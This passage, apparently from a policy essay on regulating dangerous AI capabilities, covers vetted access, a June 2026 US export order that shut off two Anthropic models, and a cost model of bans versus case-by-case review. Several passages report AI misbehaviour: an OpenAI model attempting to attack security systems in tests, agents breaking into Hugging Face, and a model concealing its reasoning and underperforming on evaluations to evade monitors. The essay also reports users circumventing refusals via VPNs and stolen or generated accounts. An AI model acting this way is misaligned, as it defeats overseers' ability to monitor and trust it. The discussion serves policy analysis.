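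OpenAI also set the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. It deserves some credit for announcing an unwelcome result. But a statute that relied on vetted access would need someone outside the company to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the company earns money only if the answer is yes.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

A background check can confirm that an applicant is a virologist, but it can't predict what she will later do. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. His job was to work with anthrax, so he would have passed most identity checks.

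In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research by its users. One user with ties to a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Leong reported that Claude refused and that the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Other cases involved bird flu and toxic peptides from venom.

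Many of these people seem to have been real scientists, so checking their credentials would not have exposed them. Anthropic did not name the people or their institutions, saying that publicity could harm legitimate research, so outsiders can't tell how many were planning weapons and how many were doing ordinary, if risky, virology.

Some users also hid their identities. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, one used rented computers in the United States and an automatically generated account to reach Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with military ties. A company that vets only the platform learns little about the person who wrote the request.

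A thief can avoid vetting by stealing a vetted user's password. Anthropic pays contractors to look for leaked credentials on public forums and black markets, but this helps only after the theft. Giving each user a physical security key would prevent most of these thefts, though someone could still bribe an employee who holds one.

### Who decides who qualifies

Small laboratories may find it hard to qualify. A university hospital can appoint someone to watch for insider threats and divide sensitive duties among its staff, but in a laboratory of three people, the person who monitors for misuse may also be the heaviest user. OpenAI's special access programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements. These institutions request an application through their account representative, so a scientist without a representative cannot apply.

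Money is less of an obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output (about 750,000 words), and Anthropic is offering researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). But a subscription alone does not give researchers access to the restricted biology capabilities.

Foreign scientists face a further barrier if they live where the company does not offer its services. Their hospital may be close to an outbreak and need the model, but the company may be unable to verify the hospital's records or may fear that a hostile government controls it. Refusing everyone in the country is simple to administer and prevents some misuse, but it also denies the model's help to some of the patients who need it most. A partner institution in another country could run the queries for the scientists and check the designs, as long as the law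 allowed it to send them the results.

The companies can refuse applicants for almost any reason. OpenAI may suspend access "in its sole discretion" if it considers this necessary for the safety of its services or business. Anthropic has a commercial interest in biology. It has built a laboratory for physical experiments, plans its own early-stage drug research, and reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for the start-up Coefficient Bio, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. A biotech firm that Anthropic turned down would have good reason to want someone else to review the decision, though none of this is evidence of an unfair refusal.

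A legislature could set the access rules itself and leave companies to apply them. It could publish the eligibility criteria, require a decision within a fixed time, and let rejected applicants appeal to the authority. Companies would still need the power to suspend an account immediately, since waiting for permission could be dangerous. They could report each suspension to the authority and give the user reasons, unless the reasons would help someone evade the controls.

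### Models that anyone can download

These controls work only when a company runs the model itself. If a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own computers without its classifiers, and the developer has no logs to read or accounts to close. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that with a little further training.

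Open-weight models reduce the value of controls on closed ones. Suppose hospitals use a restricted AI agent to develop an antitoxin, and anyone can download a model that designs toxins almost as well as the agent. A poisoner will use the downloadable model, so restricting the agent prevents little extra harm but still delays the antitoxin. The case for strict vetting then depends on how much more capable the agent is, which the company should measure against the best downloadable model. An authority that relies on vetted access would also have to control the publication of models above the capability threshold.

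### A trusted user with an untrustworthy agent

Vetting tests only the user, so loss-of-control risk needs other safeguards, and OpenAI has a separate set for unauthorised actions by the model.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a simulation of the same kind of exercise to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The person giving the instructions was equally legitimate in every test, so the improvement came from the model.

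Astra's clean record is encouraging but not conclusive, because good test results are harder to trust when a model can conceal its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. These were mostly artificial tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, and the company found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

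Vetted access could even increase this risk, because approved users get a model that refuses less and are likely to give it longer and more difficult tasks. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's actions for all users and stops those that appear unauthorised. When the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user can review the action before the model continues. A task run through a customer's own software ends instead, so a hospital that starts a long design job in the evening could find in the morning that it had stopped after an hour.

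### Vetted access for the hospitals

Before any outbreak, the hospitals' company could vet the laboratory that will make the antitoxin. When an outbreak began, the laboratory would log in and ask for proteins that bind to the toxin, without waiting for approval. The company would send any other request to the lawful design tools. The licence's rules on isolation and on stopping after each request would still apply.

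The company should open very few accounts with full design abilities. Suppose that during an outbreak each account has a one in 10,000 chance of being obtained by a poisoner, who then has a one in 100 chance of carrying out an attack that kills a million people. Fifteen accounts at one laboratory would add a risk of 0.0015 percent, far below the break-even risk of 0.12 percent. If the company gave 20 accounts to each of 500 hospitals, the risk would be about 1 percent, roughly eight times the break-even risk. The extra accounts would not produce an antitoxin any sooner, since the same laboratory has to make and test the proteins.

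Doctors at the other hospitals need much less access. The company could give them accounts that rank only the proteins the laboratory has already made, as possible antidotes to a toxin found in a patient. Someone who stole an account would get those rankings but no new designs. The doctor with a dying patient could use such an account immediately, and the duty officer would no longer have to answer 26,000 calls a year.

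That convenience conflicts with storing the agent safely. The company has to keep the agent running to answer a doctor at three in the morning, and it can't do that while the weights are encrypted offline and the health ministry holds the key. The ministry could unlock the agent during a declared outbreak and lock it again afterwards. A doctor who met the same poison when no outbreak had been declared would have to call the duty officer and wait for someone to unlock the agent.

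## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Vetted users still lose access if the government bars the model itself. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models off for everyone, including the vetted partners who had Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. The order is the closest real parallel to a sudden designation of the hospitals' agent, although it required a licence for two named products and did not ban a capability.

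Ten days earlier, on 2 June, the White House had taken a much lighter approach in Executive Order 14409. The order created a voluntary framework for developers to submit advanced models for government review before release, and a clearinghouse for reports of software vulnerabilities. The White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

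### The letter of 12 June

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers the export regulations, uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export that previously did not need one. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

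Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

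The second provision fits the order poorly. It concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

American citizens and permanent residents could still lawfully use both models, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough. Many businesses build Claude into their own software, so a foreign employee can use it without logging in to Anthropic, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. A partial shutdown was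 risky because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department can require an export licence only if there is an export. People who use Claude over the internet receive its answers but not the model itself, whose weights stay on the provider's servers.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relies on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule probably covers Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It is much harder for the government to apply to ordinary users. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes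 hands, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology is not a release.

The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. The laboratory can do this through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But under the export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the US is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. As the Harvard Law Review essay argues, it is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently.

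A second argument is that some of the models' answers might themselves count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use certain items. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable. The argument would support blocking dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate them from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not particular kinds of answer.

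In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Its passage suggests that Commerce lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. The government's claim looks fairly strong for the weights and weak for ordinary users.

No court has decided the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Legion depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It claimed that the order exceeded Commerce's powers and was causing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in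 the meantime.

Access returned eight days later, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyer complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that a federal agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A short order can end before a judge rules on it, so a lawsuit protects users only if the court grants an injunction within days.

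### How dangerous the weakness was

The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers of a weakness in the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with hacking. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly argued the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that the weakness could have given users a working cyber weapon, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In his letter, Lutnick also expressed the fear that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models.

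Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A related report said that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) cautions that this report came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

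Anthropic called the weakness narrow. It tested several other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, the shutdown took little capability away from attackers.

Many security professionals agreed. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media quoted them as arguing that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and described the work in them as defensive. She also warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders,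 since they need to find the same flaws as attackers. The toxicologist faces the same dual-use problem with Fable 5's biology classifiers.

Hoefer separates two tests that a government might apply. Under an incremental-risk test, it assesses whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing tools allow, much like the added risk in the hospitals' case. Under a capability-based test, it assesses only whether the model has a sensitive ability, as with a dangerous-capability threshold. Anthropic relied on the incremental-risk test. The best argument for the capability-based test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

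That argument is strong for a model that anyone can download, but weaker for Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off within hours. Attackers would still keep any flaws they had already found. The government published no technical evidence, so most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic and its supporters. Based on their accounts, the weakness looks too small to justify a worldwide shutdown, though officials may have had better evidence that they kept secret.

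The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. None of this proves retaliation, but the government could have answered the suspicion well by publishing criteria and applying them to every developer.

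Anthropic complained that Commerce had used no clear or fair process, but it did not object to government power over releases in general. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The company also warned that if recalling a model over one narrow weakness became the general standard, it would halt all new frontier releases, because no developer can yet make safeguards perfect.

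### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". An annex to his letter listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Neither side appears to have published the names, and Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies would qualify.

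The waiver extended to foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic therefore had to confirm only that a user belonged to a listed organisation, not where each person came from. This removed the practical problem that had led to the total shutdown.

| Dates in 2026 | Foreign nationals for whom Anthropic needed a licence | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
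|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | None | The public | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12–26 June | All | None | None |
| 26–30 June | All for Fable 5; for Mythos 5, all except staff of listed organisations and Anthropic | None | Listed US institutions, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | None | The public | A set of US organisations, with more partners to follow |

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It went only to known organisations, while Fable 5's safety depended on classifiers that officials had begun to doubt. The waiver was a form of vetted-user access in which the government chose the users.

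The letter left out many legitimate users. It did not mention Fable 5, so the general public kept waiting. Foreign companies and allied governments also kept waiting, and some complained about depending on decisions in Washington. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Anthropic's defensive programme, Project Glasswing, so some earlier partners may also have been left off the list. Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences for the excluded users, but Commerce had published no criteria for granting them. Lutnick also reserved the power to change the list at any time or to bring back the licence requirement, according to the newsletter The State of AI.

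On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. It did so at the administration's request, without a formal order.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. But Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, and worked with the government on adding other partners, including foreign ones. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the order ended.

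### The terms of the release

The public benefit of cyber defence seems to have determined who got Mythos 5 first, but the reason Lutnick gave for allowing access at all was that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The full release likewise followed changes that reduced the risk, not a finding that the models' benefits outweighed it.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and said the classifier blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. If the researchers did think the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the original order looks weaker.

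The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to refine it but gave no figure for these errors. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* predicted that the change would make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence, so part of the order's burden on defensive work continued after it ended.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

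- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt notice of serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such weaknesses. The scale would rate a weakness by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is Hoefer's incremental-risk test. If Commerce had used such a scale in June, Amazon's report would probably have scored low, at least on Anthropic's account of the facts. But the scale is the industry's own proposal, and Commerce has made no known promise to follow it.

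Members of Congress objected mainly to the lack of rules. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade him to lift the requirement. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies.

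Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August. They accepted that it might have been responding to real dangers, but criticised "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wanted affected companies to get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they press a developer to change a model under threat of export controls, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a framework. A licensing statute could give companies the procedures the senators wanted.

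### What users lost in 18 days

Nobody appears to have measured what medicine, science or cyber defence lost during the shutdown. The House members listed health care and scientific research among the fields that rely on advanced models, but gave no examples of harm. A few losses are on record. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, lost access while it was evaluating these two, so an order meant to improve security interrupted an ally's safety research. Legion's developers could not do their normal work, though the company never had to prove its losses in court.

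The loss to medicine was probably small. At the time, Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to a weaker Claude model, which stayed available. Both barred models were also only three days old, so few laboratories could have depended on them. Any scientific partners with access to Mythos 5 might have lost more.

Defenders had more to lose, because finding software flaws was the main purpose of Mythos 5. But they could still use other models, and if those models found the same flaws, as Anthropic argued, the loss was probably limited too. Anthropic and its supporters can't easily claim both that the two models offered attackers nothing new and that defenders suffered badly without them, unless defenders relied on abilities that Amazon's report did not cover.

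The greater harm may be lost trust. Stamos feared that developers trying to avoid a similar order would remove abilities that defenders need. The senators warned that customers would switch to Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the shutdown. That is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy. The senators also gave a more concrete example. The company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American ones refused too many of its requests. But those refusals came from the developers' safeguards, not from the June order.

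### The hospitals under a similar order

If Commerce had sent such a letter about the hospitals' agent during the outbreak, and the hospitals had waited 14 days for a place on the list, 240 of the 1,200 people they expected to save would have died. If foreign hospitals had waited the full 18 days, about 310 would have died. An American hospital might have got onto the list, since the US government counts health care as critical infrastructure. But officials were choosing organisations for cyber defence, and could easily have left off a project to design an antitoxin.

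Emergency powers can be better designed than this. Clause 29 of the UK draft, for instance, requires the minister to consider milder measures first and sets a time limit on the direction. The June letter had no published equivalent of these limits.

The order's quick end in June is poor evidence that a capability ban would also be lifted quickly. Commerce had required a licence because of a reported weakness, which Anthropic could address with a new classifier. A ban based on what the model can do would have remained in force, because the model's abilities had not changed.

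The episode also didn't test how well officials can weigh benefits over time, because they never had to decide whether to renew the waiver, reject a doubtful applicant or punish a listed user who broke the conditions. The order does show that a rule against some users can become a ban on all users if the provider can't tell those users from everyone else.

### Later controls up to December 2026

Commerce does not appear to have issued another public order against a named model by early December 2026. Its main new rule on AI took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS can also extend this requirement by notifying a particular company,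 much as it did with Anthropic.

The November rule gives users far more warning than the June letter did. BIS published it and invited comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain licences, and BIS will review applications case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The rule also excludes commercial recommendation systems that do not generate content, if the company makes a submission to BIS. No comparable exclusion for medical research appears in the published summaries.

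The rule avoids the legal question that Legion raised. It controls remote computing through a licence on the chips, which are physical goods, so it does not depend on treating the use of a model as an export. BIS also removed a Biden-era control on the weights of the most advanced models, which it had already declined to enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To bar another hosted model through export law, the government may therefore have to send another letter like Lutnick's and defend the same disputed theory in court.

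## Flat bans and case-by-case review compared by their errors

BIS will decide case by case which data centres get licences under its November chip rule. It could have refused them all, which would have been simpler but would also have stopped harmless work. An authority that enforces a capability ban faces the same choice. A flat ban has no exceptions, so it stops every use of a barred system, including uses whose benefit outweighs the risk they add. Case-by-case review lets many of these uses go ahead, but reviewers will also approve some uses they should have refused. The better choice depends on how often each mistake happens and how serious it is.

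### When to settle a question in advance

Lawyers treat the choice between a flat ban and case-by-case review as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what counts as too fast, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the effort the two require. A rule takes more work to write, since lawmakers have to study the problem first, but a standard takes more work to use, since every driver has to predict what a court will think and every court has to study the facts again. It is also easier to find out what a rule requires, which makes people more likely to follow it.

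Much therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose an authority needs $20 million of research to write a precise exemption for antitoxin work, and the exemption cuts the cost of each decision from $100,000 to $10,000. The research pays for itself after about 220 applications. If AI changes so fast that the authority has to repeat the research every two years, it needs that many applications in each two-year period to break even. An authority that expects a dozen a year should judge them one at a time.

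A licence avoids some of the drawbacks of a standard, because a hospital learns whether its use is allowed before it acts. Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail. A flat ban is crude because its drafters made no distinctions, not because they wrote it in advance. An exemption for 100 protein designs a week is also a rule written in advance, but it is much more detailed.

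### Why a rule cannot yield to every good reason

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) uses a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign to show that a rule is a generalisation that will sometimes cover too much or too little. The restaurant wants to keep out animals that bother its customers, but the sign also excludes a well-behaved guide dog and doesn't exclude bears. A doorman who follows the rule turns the guide dog away. A doorman who decides whether each animal would bother anyone is using the sign only as a rule of thumb.

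Most people would let a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs and still say the restaurant had a rule. But Schauer argues that an official who may set a rule aside for any good reason has to look for such reasons in every case, even when she ends up applying the rule. An AI ban with an exception for every use that has a net benefit would therefore amount to case-by-case review, because the authority would have to hear every applicant in full and no case would be decided in advance.

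Schauer describes a middle position in which officials apply the rule unless they have "a reason of great strength" not to. Under an AI ban of this kind, officials would quickly reject a company offering a modest benefit but give a full hearing to a hospital facing an outbreak. One objection is that officials can't tell whether a reason is strong without weighing it, so they would still have to judge every case. But a quick look can often be enough. For example, an authority could reject any application that doesn't claim it would save at least 100 lives, although applicants would soon inflate their claims to meet the threshold.

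Lawmakers may also worry that they can't list every emergency that deserves an exception. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that nobody could fully state a legal rule's exceptions. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, argues that such a rule can still bind people. If he is right, a ban can allow an exception for a virus that lawmakers didn't foresee and still be binding.

Schauer holds that rules mainly allocate power. A flat ban leaves officials much less to decide than case-by-case review does. Someone who doubts that the reviewers will be competent or independent therefore has a good reason to prefer a flat ban, even if ideal reviewers would do better.

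### Rules and review for frontier AI

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles for the most capable AI systems, closely overseeing how developers follow them, and writing more specific rules over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators know less than developers. Under those conditions, a detailed rule could soon be out of date. They accept that more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

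Their advice concerns safety measures for systems that developers may lawfully build, and it doesn't transfer easily to a ban. A regulator who finds a safety plan inadequate can usually demand a better one. But a reviewer who poorly understands the risks of a banned system will approve more unsound uses, and a mistake could do great harm. So although ignorance of the risks is a reason to keep ordinary safety rules flexible, it may also be a reason to keep a ban rigid.

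*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the conditions that make case-by-case approval work for medicines. The FDA can identify the product, a molecule, and its maker. It can see that a trial is under way and knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage. Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly because users can modify a model after approval, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of its harms, and a developer may run tests that the regulator never sees.

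They don't conclude that approval is impossible, since better tests and more experience could improve the fit. Unlike a flat ban, an approval process also gives a company a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to behave well because it will need approval for its next product.

Opponents of approval doubt that it would deliver these gains. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that worries about AI and cybersecurity are legitimate but calls government approval the wrong response. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained after the Fable 5 shutdown that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Without published criteria, developers bear the cost of a review but get little of the certainty a licence should provide.

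### A cost model

A simple model shows when review is worth its mistakes. Review does better than a flat ban if

s(1 − r)b > (1 − s)ah + c,

where

- s is the share of applications that are sound
- r is the share of sound applications that reviewers wrongly refuse
- a is the share of unsound applications that they wrongly approve
- b is the benefit of a sound use
- h is the expected harm of an unsound use
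- c is the cost of reviewing one application.

The left side is the benefit that review allows and a flat ban would lose. The right side is the harm that review fails to stop, plus the cost of the reviewers. Economists call this a screening problem, and Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz gave it its standard form. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the same form to groups of AI reviewers, which must accept or reject proposals without directly observing which are good.

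Suppose 950 of 1,000 applications are sound, and each sound use is worth $10 million. Each review costs $100,000, and reviewers wrongly refuse 20 percent of the sound applications and wrongly approve 5 percent of the unsound ones. They therefore approve 760 sound uses, worth $7.6 billion, and an average of 2.5 unsound ones. Subtracting $100 million in review costs leaves $7.5 billion, so the break-even value of h, the average harm per unsound approval, is $3 billion.

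American regulators commonly value preventing one death at a little over $10 million. At $10 million per death, an unsound use with a 0.03 percent chance of an attack that kills a million people has an expected harm of $3 billion. That chance is small, but most ordinary misuse would do far less damage.

The starting values are only illustrative. The next table changes one or two of them at a time.

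| Change from the starting values | Break-even harm per unsound use |
|---|---|
| None | $3 billion |
| Wrongful approvals fall from 5 to 1 percent | $15 billion |
| Wrongful approvals rise to 20 percent | $750 million |
| Sound applications rise from 95 to 99 percent | $15.6 billion |
| Sound applications fall to 80 percent | $630 million |
| Sound applications fall to 50 percent | $156 million |
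| Wrongful refusals rise from 20 to 50 percent | $1.9 billion |
| Review costs ten times as much | $2.6 billion |
| Wrongful refusals rise to 50 percent and wrongful approvals fall to 1 percent | $9.3 billion |

The result depends mostly on the rate of wrongful approvals and the mix of applicants. The cost of review has little effect, and even a large rise in wrongful refusals matters much less than a fourfold rise in wrongful approvals. Stricter reviewers who refuse half of all sound applications to cut wrongful approvals to 1 percent do better than the original reviewers if h is above about $1.4 billion. If h is lower, the benefits lost through the extra refusals outweigh the harm prevented.

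The break-even harm also depends on the size of the benefit. The hospitals expect to save 1,200 lives, worth $12 billion on the same scale. If every sound application were that valuable, the break-even harm would rise to about $3.6 trillion, or a 36 percent chance of the million-death attack. This favours a ban with exceptions only for very strong reasons, as long as reviewers can tell true claims of such large benefits from false ones.

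Review also has to do better than having no ban. With the starting values, letting everyone go ahead without review is best if h is below about $42 million, review is best if h is between $42 million and $3 billion, and a flat ban is best above that.

### Where the model is too simple

#### Applicants who hide their purpose

The model multiplies an average error rate by an average harm, but the most dangerous applicants may also be the best at deceiving reviewers. Suppose the average unsound use would do $2 billion of harm, which is below the break-even figure. On the starting values, wrongful approvals would do $5 billion of harm per 1,000 applications, less than the $7.5 billion gained. But if all the harm comes from one of the 50 unsound applicants, that applicant would do $100 billion of harm. If it has a 50 percent chance of fooling reviewers, the expected loss is $50 billion, even if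 reviewers catch enough of the others to keep the average error rate at 5 percent.

A lenient reviewer also attracts more dangerous applicants, so s falls as a rises. Under a flat ban, nobody has a reason to invent a medical purpose, because no purpose qualifies for an exception.

#### Reviewers who depend on developers

The developer usually runs the tests and decides which results to show reviewers. If a test wrongly clears an unsound system 5 percent of the time, a developer that runs it three times and submits only the best result raises the error rate to about 14 percent, which lowers the break-even harm to about $1 billion. Reviewers therefore need to know about every run.

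Even drug regulators have trouble getting evidence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. They contrast AI oversight with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

An authority could require two separate teams to approve each application. If their errors were independent, wrongful approvals would fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the break-even harm would rise to about $47 billion. That figure includes the doubled cost of review and allows for more wrongful refusals. But two teams that read the same company's evidence will often make the same mistakes. If the second team also approves half of the applications that the first team wrongly approves, the break-even harm is only $4.7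 billion.

#### Pressure to widen the exceptions

A company that wants an exception could gain a great deal, while the added risk is spread thinly across everyone else. The company therefore has more reason to lobby for the exception than anyone has to oppose it. Each approval also gives the next applicant a precedent to cite. If the rate of wrongful approvals grew by half every year, it would reach 25 percent after four years, and the break-even harm would drop below $600 million.

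A flat ban resists this pressure better, because a company would have to get the law changed, which would also help its competitors. But if voters learn that the ban blocks a cure for a disease their children have, the legislature might repeal all of it. A narrow exception could help the ban survive, if it stays narrow. The exemption for CFC inhalers stayed narrow, but the emergency authorisations for beet pesticides did not.

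#### Races between states

The model also assumes that a flat ban prevents all harm from the applications it stops. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, warns that overly restrictive rules may drive development to places with less oversight. If half of the unsound developers would move abroad and do the same harm there, while hospitals couldn't move, the break-even harm would double to $6 billion. If sound developers could move just as easily, the figure would hardly change, because the ban would also prevent less benefit. Possible relocation therefore supports case-by-case review only if unsound developers are more mobile than sound ones.

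Exceptions also make a treaty between governments harder to verify. Under a flat ban, inspectors who find a barred system running know at once that someone has broken the treaty. If the treaty allows medical use, they have to establish what the system is doing. A rival state may suspect that the medical work is a cover, as it was at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, and that suspicion could lead it to build its own system.

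#### Irreversible harm

Reviewers can learn from an ordinary mistake, but not from one that ends civilisation. If they wrongly approve 2.5 of 1,000 applications a year, and each wrongful approval has a one in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation, the chance of that happening within 50 years is about 12 percent. A legislature that chooses a flat ban can still allow case-by-case review once tests have improved.

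But delay also does irreversible harm, because some patients die during it. Carpenter and Ezell caution that merely being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the most restrictive response. The argument for waiting is strong if there is a credible route from the use to catastrophe and reviewers are likely to learn something useful in the meantime, but if neither is true, patients die without any benefit from the delay.

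### Errors in the threshold

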